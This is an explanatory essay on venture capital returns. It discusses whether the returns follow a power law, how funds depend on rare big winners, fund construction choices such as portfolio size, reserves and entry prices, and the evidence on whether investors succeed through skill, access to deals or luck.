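
| Source | What it measures | Exponent as reported | Tail exponent a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azevedo and colleagues | Founders' payoffs | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Farina and colleagues | Multiples on early-stage investments | 2.05 | 1.05 |
| Othman | Multiples on AngelList investments that gained value | About 2.3 | About 1.3 |
| Reaction Wheel | 16 estimates of several kinds | 1.68 to 2.27 | 0.68 to 1.27 |

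Of Reaction Wheel's 16 estimates, 14 imply an infinite mean. But many of the estimates come from published summary charts, and the essay puts their likely error at 0.1 to 0.2, which is enough to change whether several of them imply a finite or an infinite mean.

### The 7x problem

The power law fitted by Farina and colleagues closely matches the share of investments that lose money, but it implies an implausibly high average return. With their density exponent of 2.05 and minimum return of 0.35x, 67% of investments would return less than 1x, compared with 65% in Correlation's first count. The mean return would be 7.35x (1.05 × 0.35 ÷ 0.05).

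No broad venture portfolio earns that much. A $100 million fund that invested $80 million and earned 7.35x on it would pay its limited partners about $490 million after fees and carry, or 4.9x. Funds of the 2010 to 2016 vintages were at about 2.0x in their sixth year, according to NVCA.

Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2026) had no valuations for the 26,522 startups in *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?*, so they divided the size of each startup's next funding round by the size of its current one, and counted the ratio as zero if no new round came within three years. The mean ratio was 1.78, which is a rough stand-in for a return but is also far below 7x.

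The excess comes from the top of the curve. Farina and colleagues point out that a Pareto distribution has no upper limit, while the best venture investments of the past two decades returned between 50x and 1,000x. Google's first outside backer made an estimated 20,000x, one of the largest known returns. The table shows how the mean changes if we count every return above a given limit as equal to that limit.

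| Largest possible multiple | Mean multiple |
|---|---|
| 50x | 1.9x |
| 100x | 2.1x |
| 1,000x | 2.6x |
| 20,000x | 3.3x |
| 1,000,000x | 4.0x |
| No limit | 7.35x |

Almost half of the 7.35x therefore depends on investments that return more than a million times their cost. Tallybird's seed investors bought in at a $20 million valuation, so a return that large would require the company to be worth over $20 trillion, even without dilution. Cutting the curve off at a realistic maximum (truncation) lowers the mean to a believable level.

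The curve is also wrong at the bottom. Its minimum of 0.35x means no investment can lose more than 65%, but most losing investments return close to nothing. In AngelList data that Farina and colleagues cite, investments that lost money lost 81% on average. Using that figure for the losers lowers the mean by only about 0.25x, so this correction matters much less than the upper limit. With this correction and an upper limit of 1,000x, the mean is about 2.4x.

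Another solution is to treat losses separately and fit a Pareto distribution only to the winners, as Othman does. Correlation's profit figures roughly fit this approach. Suppose half of all capital loses money, and the multiples on the other half follow a Pareto distribution that starts at 1x with a tail exponent of 1.5. The top 20% of all capital would then earn 91% of the winners' gains and the top 5% would earn 65%, close to the 90% and 63% that Correlation reports. The winners would average 3x, so the whole portfolio would return 1.5x plus whatever the losers paid back.

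This exponent is well above the 1.05 that Farina and colleagues use, although both curves fit some of Correlation's data. Applying the top-share formula directly to Correlation's figures would give different exponents again, 1.07 from the top 20% and 1.18 from the top 5%, because the formula assumes that there are no losing investments and that the shares are of money returned.

### Is it a power law at all?

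The main alternative to a power law is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of a result follows a bell curve. It arises when a company's value changes by many random percentages, one after another. A lognormal is also lopsided, with many poor results and a few very good ones, but its mean and variance are always finite. On a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, a power-law tail is a straight line, while a lognormal bends downward because its extreme results become rare faster.

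The share of value held by the top investments can't by itself distinguish a power law from a lognormal distribution. *The Risk and Return of Venture Capital* (Cochrane, 2004) estimated that the logarithm of a venture investment's yearly return has a standard deviation of 89%. If investments grew at random for five years with that much variation, the resulting lognormal distribution would give the top 1% about 37% of the total value. A Pareto distribution, which is a power law, would give them 35% with Othman's exponent of 1.3.

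Several researchers found that a lognormal distribution fits venture returns well. Cochrane used one to describe returns on startups that had gone public or been sold. Scherer (1996), in *The Size Distribution of Profits from Innovation*, compared the lognormal with a power law on university patents, drugs and two large samples of technology startups, and found the results closer to lognormal.

Othman came to the opposite conclusion. In his AngelList data, a lognormal fits closely up to about 10x and then drops faster than the data. The best investment had returned over 100x, which would be virtually impossible under his fitted lognormal.

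His sample, however, mixed investments of very different ages, from one year upward. An investment made six years ago has had much more time to grow than one made last year. Pooling investments of different ages produces more extreme results than a single lognormal can describe, even if each age group is lognormal by itself.

Reaction Wheel uses a similar idea to explain why a power law might appear. Suppose every successful company grows at the same steady rate g, and each has the same chance of being sold or listed at any moment, with an average wait of i years. A company needs ln(x) ÷ g years to reach a multiple of x, and the chance that it is still unsold by then is:

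P(X > x) = e^(−ln(x) ÷ (g × i)) = x^(−1 ÷ (g × i))

This is a Pareto tail with an exponent of 1 ÷ (g × i), where g is the continuous growth rate and i is the average wait. If companies grow 30% a year, a continuous rate of 0.26, and the average wait is four years, the exponent is 0.96. Faster growth or longer waits would lower it. In the model, great companies differ from ordinary ones only in how long they keep growing.

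However, real companies' growth slows as they age. Abe Othman of AngelList told the investor network Kauffman Fellows that a startup can expect to grow about as much in its first year as in its third and fourth years combined (*Venture Returns With Abe Othman of AngelList*, 2019). If growth slows with age, the oldest companies never reach the multiples in Reaction Wheel's model, and there are fewer very large returns than a power law predicts.

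Data on company size also point to a limit. *Under the weight of heavy tails* (Crawford, Joo and Aguinis, 2024) tested four types of distribution on about 22,000 young and fast-growing companies in the United States, Europe and Australia. A pure power law was rarely the best fit. Revenue followed a power law that drops off at the top, and the number of employees followed a lognormal distribution. Many earlier studies had found power laws in similar data, but they often tested only whether a power law was plausible, not whether another distribution fit better. An investor's return depends on the price paid as well as the company's size, but a limit on revenue makes unlimited returns hard to believe.

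More data may not settle the question. Stock markets produce new prices all day, while a startup may go a year or more between valuations. Yet *Empirical Distributions of Log-Returns*, a study of stock-market returns, reports that the estimated exponent kept rising as the researchers looked at increasingly extreme price changes, with no sign of leveling off. In a true power law, the exponent would stay constant.

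For most purposes, "power law" is a reasonable shorthand for returns that depend on a few large winners. But using the formula to predict returns larger than any in the data is risky.

### Why averages mislead

Even if a Pareto distribution were exactly right, most investors would earn less than its average. With the curve whose mean is 7.35x, a typical portfolio of 100 investments would average only about 2x, and one of 10,000 about 3x, because the investments that raise the mean to 7.35x are too rare to appear in most portfolios. A few lucky portfolios would do far better. An observed average of 2x or 3x therefore does not disprove the curve by itself, but it does show that the theoretical mean is a poor forecast for a typical portfolio.

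The available records can also make the average return look too high. Researchers usually learn what a startup is worth only when it raises money, goes public or is sold, and all of these are more likely after it has done well. Cochrane gives an extreme example in which every company goes public as soon as its value has risen tenfold. Every recorded return would then be a tenfold gain, whatever investors earned across all their companies.

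In his data, the average return on companies that had gone public or been sold was 698%. After he estimated how likely companies were to drop out of the records at each value, the average for all investments was 59% a year. The two figures cover different lengths of time, but most of the apparent success came from counting only the companies that had gone public or been sold.

Estimates of the exponent are uncertain too, since they depend on the few largest results. The standard error is roughly the estimate divided by √k, where k is the number of results in the tail. With 100 results and an estimate of 1.1, the plausible range is about 0.9 to 1.3, so we can't tell from the data whether the mean is finite.

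Some investment advice depends on whether the mean return is infinite. In *Startup Growth and Venture Returns* (2019), AngelList researcher Othman reported that returns on winning seed investments had an infinite mean. He wrote that missing the best seed deal could cause a "theoretically infinite amount of regret", and advised investors to back every credible startup at that stage. According to Kauffman Fellows, the infinite mean appeared only once startups were a little over five years old. In a second article six months later, Othman used a broader sample of early investments and found a tail exponent of 1.3, which implies a finite mean. He also noted an "unsettling implication" of an infinite mean, which is that any early-stage investment would be worth making at any price.

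## How do investors turn these odds into decisions?

Suppose a fund makes 30 seed investments of $3 million each, and they turn out like this:

| Companies | Each returns | Total returned |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | Nothing | $0 |
| 7 | 1x | $21M |
| 4 | 4x | $48M |
| 1 | 50x | $150M |

The fund gets back $219 million on $90 million, or 2.4x. More than two thirds of the $219 million comes from one company. The next table shows how the result changes if one thing goes differently.

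| Change | Fund's multiple | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4x | |
| Three of the failures return 1x | 2.5x | +0.1x |
| The winner returns 100x | 4.1x | +1.7x |
| The fund pays 50% more for every stake | 1.6x | −0.8x |
| The fund misses the winner and backs another failure | 0.8x | −1.7x |

These multiples are before fees. If the managers charge 2% a year for ten years, the limited partners must commit $112.5 million for the fund to have $90 million to invest. After fees and carry, they receive about $198 million, or 1.8x. Without the winner, they would receive 0.6x.

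The fund depends on one company mainly because of the size of its largest win, rather than its failure rate. Reaction Wheel's *Power Laws in Venture Portfolio Construction* (2017) describes a rule of thumb with less extreme returns, in which 40% of investments return nothing, 30% return 1x, 20% return 3x and 10% return 10x. Thirty investments with those results would return 1.9x overall, and still 1.6x without the best one.

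### Could one company repay the whole fund?

Because of this dependence, Peter Thiel, co-founder of PayPal and the venture firm Founders Fund, tells investors to back only companies that could return the value of the entire fund. The rule appears in a passage from his book *Zero to One*, reproduced in Value Investing World's *The biggest secret in venture capital* (2014), where he calls it scary because it eliminates the vast majority of possible investments.

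An investor can apply the rule with one division:

sale price needed = size of the fund ÷ share of the company the fund will own at the exit

Say the fund puts $3 million into the seed round of Tallybird, the invented bookkeeping startup, at a post-money valuation of $20 million. The fund owns 15%, which later rounds dilute to 8%. Tallybird would have to sell for about $1.4 billion to repay the $112.5 million fund. A sale for $100 million would make the founders rich but bring the fund only $8 million. An investor who follows Thiel's rule will therefore turn down a startup that is likely to succeed modestly if its market is too small to support a billion-dollar company.

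A high multiple is not enough to repay a fund if the investment was small. Andreessen Horowitz made 312 times its money on the photo-sharing app Instagram, but the proceeds covered only a small part of its $1.5 billion fund. At the same price, the firm would have had to invest about $4.8 million to repay the fund.

Hany Nada, who invests through a small fund at the venture firm ACME, thinks investors have drawn the wrong conclusion from such arithmetic. In *The Myth of the VC Power Law*, Nada (2026) accepts that a few enormous exits produce much of the industry's total value, but argues that an individual fund doesn't need one of them. A fund that owns 8% of a company sold for $1 billion receives $80 million, which is 1.6 times the size of a $50 million fund but 0.08 times the size of a $1 billion fund.

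His count of American exits shows how much this matters.

| Exit value | Exits, 2016–2025 | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| $100M to $1B | 1,495 | $340B |
| $1B to $10B | 342 | $675B |
| Over $10B | 27 | $820B |

A $1 billion fund with an 8% stake in a company needs a $12.5 billion exit to recover the whole fund from that one investment, and at most 27 companies in ten years were large enough. A $50 million fund with the same stake needs an exit of only $625 million. Nada calculates that to return 4x before fees, the $1 billion fund would need stakes of 8% to 10% in companies worth $40 billion to $50 billion in total, which is more than 2% of the value of all the exits in his table.

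The arithmetic is right, but it is consistent with Thiel's rule, which already depends on the size of the fund. A smaller fund can satisfy the rule with a smaller company, but it still needs a rare one. The fund in the worked example is small by industry standards, and its winner had to sell for almost $1.9 billion. Only 369 American exits in ten years were above $1 billion. Many funds also own less than 8% of a company when it exits. Nada puts the average venture fund's stake at 5% to 7% when a company lists its shares, and at 5% the fund in the example would need a $2.25 billion exit. He offers no figures on whether small funds have earned more.

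### Why investors accept so many losses

The fund in the example can lose at most $3 million on a bad investment, but it would miss out on $150 million by turning down the winner. An investment with a 2% chance of returning 50x and a 98% chance of returning nothing breaks even on average. If the chance of 50x rises to 3%, the expected return is 1.5x, even though the investment will still almost certainly fail.

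This is why investors remember the companies they turned down. Kerr and colleagues write that a friend invited David Cowan, a partner at Bessemer Venture Partners, to meet Google's two founders, who were renting space in her garage. Cowan reportedly asked how he could leave the house without going near the garage. Bessemer now publishes an "anti-portfolio", a list of the successful companies it rejected. Fred Wilson of Union Square Ventures has written about passing on Airbnb in 2009, when his firm couldn't imagine air mattresses on living room floors replacing hotel rooms.

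The best-known evidence for tolerating losses comes from Horsley Bridge, a limited partner that has invested in hundreds of venture funds since 1985. *Performance Data and the 'Babe Ruth' Effect in Venture Capital* (Dixon, 2015), published for Andreessen Horowitz, reports its results. About 6% of the investments, which made up 4.5% of the dollars invested, produced around 60% of the money returned. The effect is named after Babe Ruth, who was one of baseball's greatest hitters even though he struck out often.

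Dixon sorted the funds by performance and compared their "home runs", investments that returned more than 10x. Better funds had more home runs and bigger ones, averaging about 20x in good funds and almost 70x in great ones. Bad funds lost money on many of their investments. Good funds lost money less often, but great funds lost money more often than good ones.

Dixon concludes that the best investors take big risks, and either win big or lose big. The data don't establish this, because luck alone can produce the same pattern. If thousands of funds each made 30 random investments with the example fund's odds, every investment would have an 18 in 30 chance of failing and a 1 in 30 chance of returning 50x. On average, 64% of investments would fail in the funds that made no profit, 52% in the funds that made a profit without a 50x winner, and 59% in the funds that had at least one. A fund without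 a big winner needs unusually few failures to make money, while a fund with one can make money with the usual number. The Horsley Bridge figures show that a fund can do extremely well with a high loss ratio, but not that taking more risks would improve a mediocre fund.

Industry-wide returns also depend heavily on the number of big wins. Correlation Ventures compared the average return on American venture investments in each exit year since 1990 with the share of dollars that returned 10x or more. The correlation was 0.98, where 1 is perfect. The firm concluded that many investors are right to aim for very large wins and avoid companies whose potential is limited from the start.

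The same trade-off appears in employment. Using census data, Kerr and colleagues compared companies that received venture money between 1986 and 1997 with others of the same industry, age and starting size. By 2007, 75% of the venture-backed companies had shut down, compared with 66% of the others. But the surviving venture-backed companies employed 3.6 times as many people as all the venture-backed companies had at the start. In the other group, the survivors employed 0.67 times as many people as the full group had at the start. Venture investors probably chose companies that would have grown faster anyway, so their money may explain only part of the difference.

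### How investors say they decide

Few investors calculate odds as neatly as in the worked fund example. Gompers, Gornall and colleagues surveyed 885 investors at 681 venture firms between November 2015 and March 2016 for *How do venture capitalists make decisions?* (2019). The average firm considered about 200 companies a year and invested in four.

Finance textbooks recommend net present value, which converts a company's expected future cash into today's money. Only 22% of the investors used it, while 63% used multiples. Among early-stage investors, 17% used no financial measure and 31% did not forecast cash flows. They had some reason not to forecast, since investors reported that fewer than 30% of their companies met their projections. Among all investors, 44% said they often made investment decisions on gut feeling, and only 11% analyzed their past investments quantitatively.

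Investors who used multiples required 5.5x on average, with early-stage investors asking for 7.5x and late-stage investors for 3.2x. Because winners must cover the losses, the multiple they need depends on how much of the money goes into successes:

multiple needed on the successes = target for the whole fund ÷ share of the money that goes into successes

In the worked fund, 40% of the money goes into companies that return anything, so those companies must return an average of 6.1x for the fund to reach 2.4x. If investors expect 5.5x from a company that succeeds, and 60% of their investments return nothing, they will earn 2.2x overall.

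Half of the investors, and 63% of early-stage investors, also set the valuation by dividing the amount they planned to invest by the percentage they wanted to own. An investor who has $3 million to spend and wants 15% gets a post-money valuation of $20 million (3 ÷ 0.15) without forecasting anything. The percentage matters because the fund-repaying test depends on it.

The survey probably overrepresents successful investors. Gompers and colleagues recruited heavily from top business schools, and the median respondent ranked their previous fund in the top quarter of the industry. Respondents said 24% of their exits had lost money and 9% had returned more than 10x, which is much better than the industry-wide figures. But the rates of stock-market listings they reported were close to those in an independent database.

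### Paying in stages

Investors who fund a startup in installments can lose less if it fails, even without predicting the failure. Kerr and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a project that costs $110 to commercialize. It has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000 and is otherwise worthless, so anyone who funds it all at once loses $10 on average.

Now suppose a test can show whether the project is promising. It has a 10% chance of a good result, and after a good result the project has a 10% chance of success, so the overall chance is still 1%. After a good result, the investor can spend $110 on a 10% chance of $10,000, which is worth $890 on average, after subtracting the $110. After a bad result, the investor stops and saves the $110. Since a good result comes up one time in ten, the test is worth paying for if it costs less than $89. At that price, the project is a good investment because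 the investor can stop partway, though it would not be worth funding outright.

Funding rounds work similarly, because investors see how a startup has done before deciding whether to invest more. A new outside investor at each round gives a second opinion on whether the company deserves more money. According to Kerr and colleagues, some of the best venture firms abandon the most startups, partly because they are good at designing tests and acting on the results. Large corporations find it harder to stop a project, since the managers in charge may fear for their careers.

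Suppose the worked fund gave each startup $1 million at first and the other $2 million, at the same share price, only after the startup reached an agreed milestone. If 12 of the 18 failures missed their milestones, the fund would save $24 million and earn 3.3x on the $66 million it invested. But if the eventual winner also missed its milestone and the fund refused the second payment, the fund would give up $100 million, far more than it saved on the failures.

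Cheaper tests also change which startups get money. Kerr and colleagues wrote in 2014 that some internet companies that would have cost $5 million to start a decade earlier could be started for under $50,000. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) argue that such savings make the option to abandon a startup much more valuable. Investors can then try out young, first-time founders whom they would previously have turned down because their chance of great success was very small.

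Funding in stages can hurt startups, because a good company may need its next round just when investors have stopped funding anyone. Investors call this financing risk. A startup can protect itself by raising more money upfront, but then its investors commit more before they know whether the product works. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf find that financing risk most harms innovative startups, where the investors' option to stop funding is worth the most.

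### Keeping money back for the winners

Funds hold back cash for later rounds and negotiate pro rata rights, which let them invest in those rounds. Investors surveyed by Gompers and colleagues were least willing to compromise on these rights.

Reserves only help if the fund is selective. Suppose each of the worked fund's 12 surviving companies raises another round at three times the original share price, and the fund invests another $3 million in each. The winner returns 16.7x on the new money, the four good companies return 1.3x, and the seven that ended at their original share price return 0.3x. Overall, the new money returns 2.0x, less than the 2.4x the fund made on its first investments. If the fund could identify the five companies that would grow and invest only in those, the new money would return 4.4x.

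Farina and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by simulation. They also assumed that the second round cost three times as much, and found that holding back half the fund for later rounds sharply reduced the chance of a high return. A fund of 50 companies with no reserve was about as likely to lose money as one of 90 companies that put 20% into later rounds. Their main simulation probably exaggerates the harm from holding money back, because it reinvests in every company, including many that would never have raised another round. They advise investing again only when the expected return is higher than on any new company the fund could back.

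Correlation Ventures recommends that investors find the two companies in ten that could still make the fund successful, and give those companies most of their time and, ideally, their capital. It observes that many investors instead spend much of their time on struggling companies.

### Eight companies or a hundred?

If one company can determine a fund's result, an investor could try to pick it carefully or invest in so many companies that the fund is bound to include it. Thiel recommends picking carefully, with "seven or eight promising companies" that could each return 10x, while Othman of AngelList recommends investing broadly.

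The table assumes that investors pick at random and that each company's result is independent of the others'. The average return is 2.4x for every size of fund.

| Companies in the fund | Chance of no 50x winner | Chance of an overall loss | Chance of 5x or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 76% | 50% | 24% |
| 30 | 36% | 28% | 8% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% | Under 1% |

A fund that invests in eight companies will probably not have a winner, but if it does, that company alone returns 6.25 times the money the fund invested. In a fund of 100 companies, each winner returns only half the money invested.

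Correlation Ventures ran this comparison on real results, building tens of thousands of random portfolios from American venture investments made since 2000. With eight companies, a portfolio had a 28% chance of an overall loss and a 10% chance of returning 5x or more. With 100 companies, those chances fell to 6% and 2%. The average return did not depend on the number of companies, but the median rose as companies were added and was close to the average at 100.

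Thiel's reason for holding so few companies is that an investor has only so many good ideas and so much time, which a calculation based on random picking leaves out. Correlation therefore repeated the calculation for an investor whose picks are twice as likely as average to return 10x or more. For a fund of eight companies, the chance of losing money fell from 28% to 21%, and the chance of returning 5x or more rose from 10% to 18%. The next section examines whether anyone can pick that well.

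To compare small funds with the whole market, Othman drew 50,000 random portfolios of ten companies from the 1,808 early investments in his AngelList data. Investing equally in all 1,808 beat 66% of those portfolios before fees and 74% after deducting fees from both. He concluded that only a fund in the top quarter would beat the early-stage market.

However, the comparison is with the typical small fund. Before fees, random ten-company funds earn the same as the market on average, because a few do extremely well. Othman's best portfolio returned about 19x. Many of the gains in his data were still on paper. Nobody could have bought everything, although AngelList does sell funds that spread money over many startups.

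Real investors' results also suggest that holding more companies helps, though this evidence has a similar weakness. *How Portfolio Size Affects Early-Stage Venture Returns* (Koh and Othman, 2020) examined 10,665 portfolios on AngelList. Almost 90% of investors with stakes in 90 or more companies had gains, at least on paper, compared with fewer than half of those with three or fewer. Each additional company was associated with a median yearly return 0.09 percentage points higher. Koh and Othman acknowledge that better investors may hold more companies, in which case adding companies would not help a less skilled investor.

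The advantage of a larger portfolio also depends on how large the biggest wins can be. When Farina and colleagues capped the return on every investment at 50x, the chance of doubling the fund's money rose until the fund had about 40 companies and then fell. With a higher cap, the chance kept rising beyond that point.

Most of these simulations also treat startups as independent, though a stock-market crash or a change in technology can affect them all. *Probabilistic Modeling of Venture Capital Portfolio Outliers* (2026) applies a method that banks use for loans, where borrowers tend to default together. In its model, a startup's chance of becoming a big winner depends partly on the startup itself and partly on factors it shares with others, namely the stock market, industry, location and type of founder. In *Beyond Picking Winners*, Liang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026) find that shared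 factors leave a portfolio's average result unchanged but make extreme results more likely. A fund with 100 startups is therefore less diversified if they all depend on the same technology.

### How much does the entry price matter?

In the example fund, paying 50% more for every stake lowers returns far more than rescuing three failures raises them. The higher price also cuts the winner's contribution from $150 million to $100 million, so that company alone no longer repays the $112.5 million fund.

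CFA Institute's *Three Levers That Drive VC Returns* (2026) argues that investors should worry less about finding rare winners and more about paying low prices and avoiding obvious failures. Scott Shane, who wrote it, is a professor of entrepreneurship and manages a fund for very young startups. He imagines 100 investments of $1 million each, of which 60 return nothing, 25 return 1.8x, 10 return 5x, four return 18x and one returns 50x. He reports that a 10% improvement in either prices or the failure rate raises after-tax returns by 10% to 12%, while a 10% improvement in the chance of the 50x winner adds much less.

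His point about prices is sound, because paying 10% less for every stake raises the return by 11% however the companies perform. The other two figures are doubtful. His listed outcomes add up to $217 million, or 2.17x, not the $260 million and 2.6x he states. Ten percent fewer failures means rescuing six companies. If each returned 1.8x, like his modest successes, the total before tax would rise by only 5%. Each would have to return 3.6x to raise the total by 10%.

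His weak result for big winners also depends on counting only the 50x company. A 10% increase in that company's contribution raises the total by 2.3%. If the four companies that return 18x are included, the gain is 5.6%, slightly more than from rescuing failures. The winner matters more in the worked fund, where a 10% increase in its contribution adds 6.8%, while cutting failures by 10%, with each rescued company returning 1x, adds 2.5%.

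Comparing equal percentage improvements also doesn't show which is easiest to achieve. CFA Institute's article argues that investors can learn to negotiate better prices, but that there is little evidence they can learn to find more big winners. But an investor who insists on a low price may lose a popular startup to a rival. If the fund in the worked example had paid 50% more for the winner alone, it would have returned 1.9x. If it had refused the higher price and backed another failure instead, it would have returned 0.8x.

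This reasoning can justify very high prices. The fund in the worked example could pay about 3.2 times as much for every stake before its return fell to what it would be without the winner. At four times the original prices, it would return only 0.6x, even with the winner. The risk of missing a winner may explain why investors keep paying prices they consider too high. More than 90% of investors surveyed by Gompers and colleagues thought unicorns were overvalued, and those who owned shares in one were just as likely to think so.

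## Can investors pick the winners, or is it mostly luck?

The 30-company fund in the previous section returned 2.4x with its 50x winner and 0.8x when it missed that company, so it matters a lot whether some investors can find such companies more often than others. An impressive track record doesn't prove that an investor can, because some investors get one through luck alone.

Suppose 1,000 venture firms each raise three funds, and every fund picks 30 startups at random. Each startup has a 1 in 30 chance of returning 50x, so the average fund has one such winner. About 26% of funds will have two or more, and those funds will typically return 4x or better before fees. About 18 of the 1,000 firms will do this three times in a row (0.264 × 0.264 × 0.264 = 1.8%). Those firms would look highly skilled to anyone choosing a fund, even though they picked their startups at random.

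### Do successful firms repeat their success?

If results were pure luck, a firm's last fund would not help predict its next one. The economists Steven Kaplan and Antoinette Schoar tested this in 2005 with a regression, which Korteweg and Sørensen (2017), in *Skill and Luck in Private Equity Performance*, describe as:

return on fund N = α + β × (return on fund N − 1) + ε

Here α and β are constants estimated from the data, and ε is the part of the return that the previous fund doesn't predict. If success doesn't persist, β is zero, but Kaplan and Schoar found that it was positive in private equity, which includes venture funds and buyout funds (funds that buy established companies). *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success* (Nanda, Samila and Sorenson, 2018) reports that the correlation between a firm's consecutive funds was nearly 0.5 overall and approached 0.7 for venture funds. Mutual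 funds show almost no such persistence.

In *Has persistence persisted in private equity?* (2023), Harris, Jenkinson and colleagues used better data, taken from limited partners' records of the cash they paid in and received. They compared 1,408 American venture funds raised between 1984 and 2015 with the S&P 500, using the public market equivalent (PME), a multiple where 1 means the fund matched the index. Firms whose previous fund ranked in the top quarter for its vintage had an average PME of 2.22 on their next fund, compared with 0.75 for firms whose previous fund ranked in the bottom quarter.

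That comparison uses final results, but a firm usually starts raising its next fund three to five years into the current one, before those results are known. Harris and colleagues therefore ranked the funds again, using only the results available at that time. The table shows how often the next fund reached the top quarter.

| Previous fund's rank | Using final results | Using results known at fundraising | Using results known at fundraising, funds since 2001 |
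|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | 45% | 33% | 30% |
| Second quarter | 25% | 28% | 24% |
| Third quarter | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| Bottom quarter | 10% | 18% | 13% |

By chance alone, about 25% would reach the top quarter in each row. A limited partner who has backed top-quarter firms since 2001 has therefore had only slightly better odds than chance.

Part of the persistence is also misleading. A firm's consecutive funds overlap in time and sometimes own shares in the same company, so a single boom can raise both funds' returns. Korteweg and Sørensen estimate that overlap accounts for 44% of the correlation in private equity returns. Chung (2010) found that a private equity fund's performance predicted that of the firm's next fund but not the two after that. For venture funds, though, Harris and colleagues found that results from two funds back still helped somewhat to predict performance, which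 is harder to explain by overlap.

After removing the effect of overlap, Korteweg and Sørensen still found lasting differences between firms. Across private equity, the top quarter of firms had expected returns 7 to 8 percentage points a year higher than the bottom quarter, after fees. But venture results vary so much that a limited partner would need to see 25 or more funds from one firm to be reasonably sure it belonged in the top quarter. A firm that raised a fund every three years would need more than 70 years to build that record.

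### Judgment or access?

Venture firms might repeat their success because they judge startups well, or because the best startups let them invest. Unlike someone buying listed shares, a venture investor needs the founder's agreement. Founders often accept a lower valuation from a prestigious investor, so a firm that gets lucky early may see better opportunities afterward.

Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation on 46,013 investments made between 1961 and 2008, according to IESE (2019), Samila's business school. For each additional stock-market listing among a venture firm's first ten investments, the listing rate among its later investments was 1.6 percentage points higher. The average rate was about 20%. About half of this advantage disappeared when the researchers compared only investments made in the same year, state, industry and funding stage.

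To test whether the rest came from picking good companies, they replaced each firm's early record with the success rate of other investors in the same markets at the same time. That rate doesn't depend on which companies the firm chose, so it captures only the benefit of investing in those markets at that time. It predicted the firm's later success just as strongly as the firm's own record did. Successful firms were also no better than others at choosing new industries and regions. But they started investing in later rounds and alongside more investors, and adjusting for those changes removed most of the remaining advantage.

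These results suggest that access to deals matters more than judgment, but they are based on how often companies go public or are acquired, not on how much investors earn. A firm that was unusually good at finding the very largest winners could therefore look ordinary by this measure.

### A small group earns most of the profit

Jackson and Strebulaev (2026) also measured profits in *Human Capital in Venture Capital*. They used archived copies of venture firms' websites to identify more than 100,000 people who had worked at American firms, and linked 16,425 of the investors among them to at least one investment. They counted an investment as a success if the startup later listed its shares, reached a $1 billion valuation, or sold for at least five times the total it had raised. Of these investors, 38% had at least one success and 6% had six or more.

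Profits were even more concentrated. Jackson and Strebulaev had enough data to estimate profits for 12,151 investors, who together had made about $1.2 trillion after subtracting the cost of their investments. The top 1%, around 120 people, accounted for 57% of this profit, and the top 5% for 90%. Some of the gains are unrealized, although the estimates value companies that have not exited at 32% below their latest post-money valuation.

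Chance could produce much of this inequality. The median investor in the profit data had backed only four companies. If everyone put equal amounts into four random startups with the example fund's odds, the top 5% of investors would still earn about half of the net profit. Real profits are concentrated further because investors put in very different amounts and some winners return far more than 50x.

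Comparing each investor's past and later results gives better evidence of lasting differences between investors. About 14% of investments succeeded overall. Investors with at least five earlier successes had a success rate 6.7 percentage points higher than those with none, even among similar companies funded in the same year. Investors who had founded or run a successful startup made about 35% more successful investments over their careers than average, while those who had led an unsuccessful one made 24% fewer.

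Yet investors' education and earlier careers did little to predict what their funds returned to limited partners. Jackson and Strebulaev suggest that successful investors may keep the benefit for themselves by charging higher fees, or that the data on fund returns may be too limited to show a connection.

### The Midas List comparison

Forbes has published the Midas List, a ranking of 100 top venture investors, every year since 2001 except 2010. The publicity from appearing on it might get an investor into better deals, but is unlikely to improve their judgment. Comparing listed investors with everyone else would not isolate the effect of the publicity, because investors have to be successful already to make the list. Jackson and Strebulaev therefore looked for investors with similar records who had missed the list.

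Forbes doesn't publish its exact method, so the researchers built their own version. Each company is worth one point per dollar of its valuation, or two if it has gone public or been acquired. Its investors share the points, with more going to those who invested early, led a round or joined the board. About 60% of the American venture investors on the Forbes list also appear in the top 100 of this reconstruction.

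Some investors made the list although the reconstruction ranked them too low, and others missed it although the reconstruction put them in the top 100. Jackson and Strebulaev compared these two groups. They measured how each group's new investments changed between the three years before the list came out and the three years after, then subtracted one group's change from the other's to cancel out any steady difference between them.

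Unexpectedly making the list raised an investor's chance of making a successful new investment in a given year by 5.5 percentage points, compared with an average of about 60%. The gain came mainly from startups that later listed or reached valuations of at least $5 billion. Companies the investors had already backed did not become more successful. Those companies should have benefited too if the investors had become better at helping startups, so Jackson and Strebulaev think better access to deals is the more likely explanation.

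They also compared the lowest-ranked investors on the list with those who, by their reconstruction, had just missed it. They found no statistically significant change in the overall success rate, whether they took five or ten people on each side of the cutoff. However, barely making the list raised the chance of backing a company that later reached $5 billion, by 14 percentage points with five people on each side and by 9 with ten.

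The near misses are estimates, though. Only 31% of the people Forbes ranked from 91st to 100th were in the reconstructed top 100. Forbes also collects information from venture firms that the reconstruction lacks. If Forbes noticed that an investor had started to find unusually good deals, that investor might have succeeded without the list. The two groups in the main comparison showed no clear difference in trend beforehand, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

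Popular startups can charge more for their shares, so investing in more valuable companies doesn't necessarily earn higher multiples. In the main comparison, making the list did not increase the chance of an exit at a high multiple, but Jackson and Strebulaev estimate that it added about $56 million in net profit to each year's new investments.

### Random portfolios look almost the same

Knicker and colleagues make the case for luck. They replaced every startup in the portfolios of 8,249 venture investors with a random one that had raised money in the same year, industry and region. They repeated this 1,000 times and compared the random portfolios with the real ones. If some investors were consistently better at finding winners, more real portfolios than random ones should have had very high scores.

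They found that scores of 5 or higher were about as common in the random portfolios as in the real ones. Real investors did slightly better only at avoiding portfolios in which no startup raised another round, which were about two percentage points less common among theirs.

They also checked whether the very best investors beat what luck would produce. The top performer out of thousands should look exceptional even if everyone picks at random, so they compared each investor with the random portfolio of the same rank. Among N random portfolios, the likelihood that the one ranked k scores M is proportional to:

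S(M)^(k − 1) × ρ(M) × F(M)^(N − k)

S(M) is the chance that a random portfolio scores above M, F(M) is the chance that it doesn't, and ρ(M) is the density of scores at M. For the kth-best portfolio to score M, k − 1 portfolios must score higher, one must score M and the rest must score lower. The best real investors did no better than the formula predicted for random portfolios, and often slightly worse.

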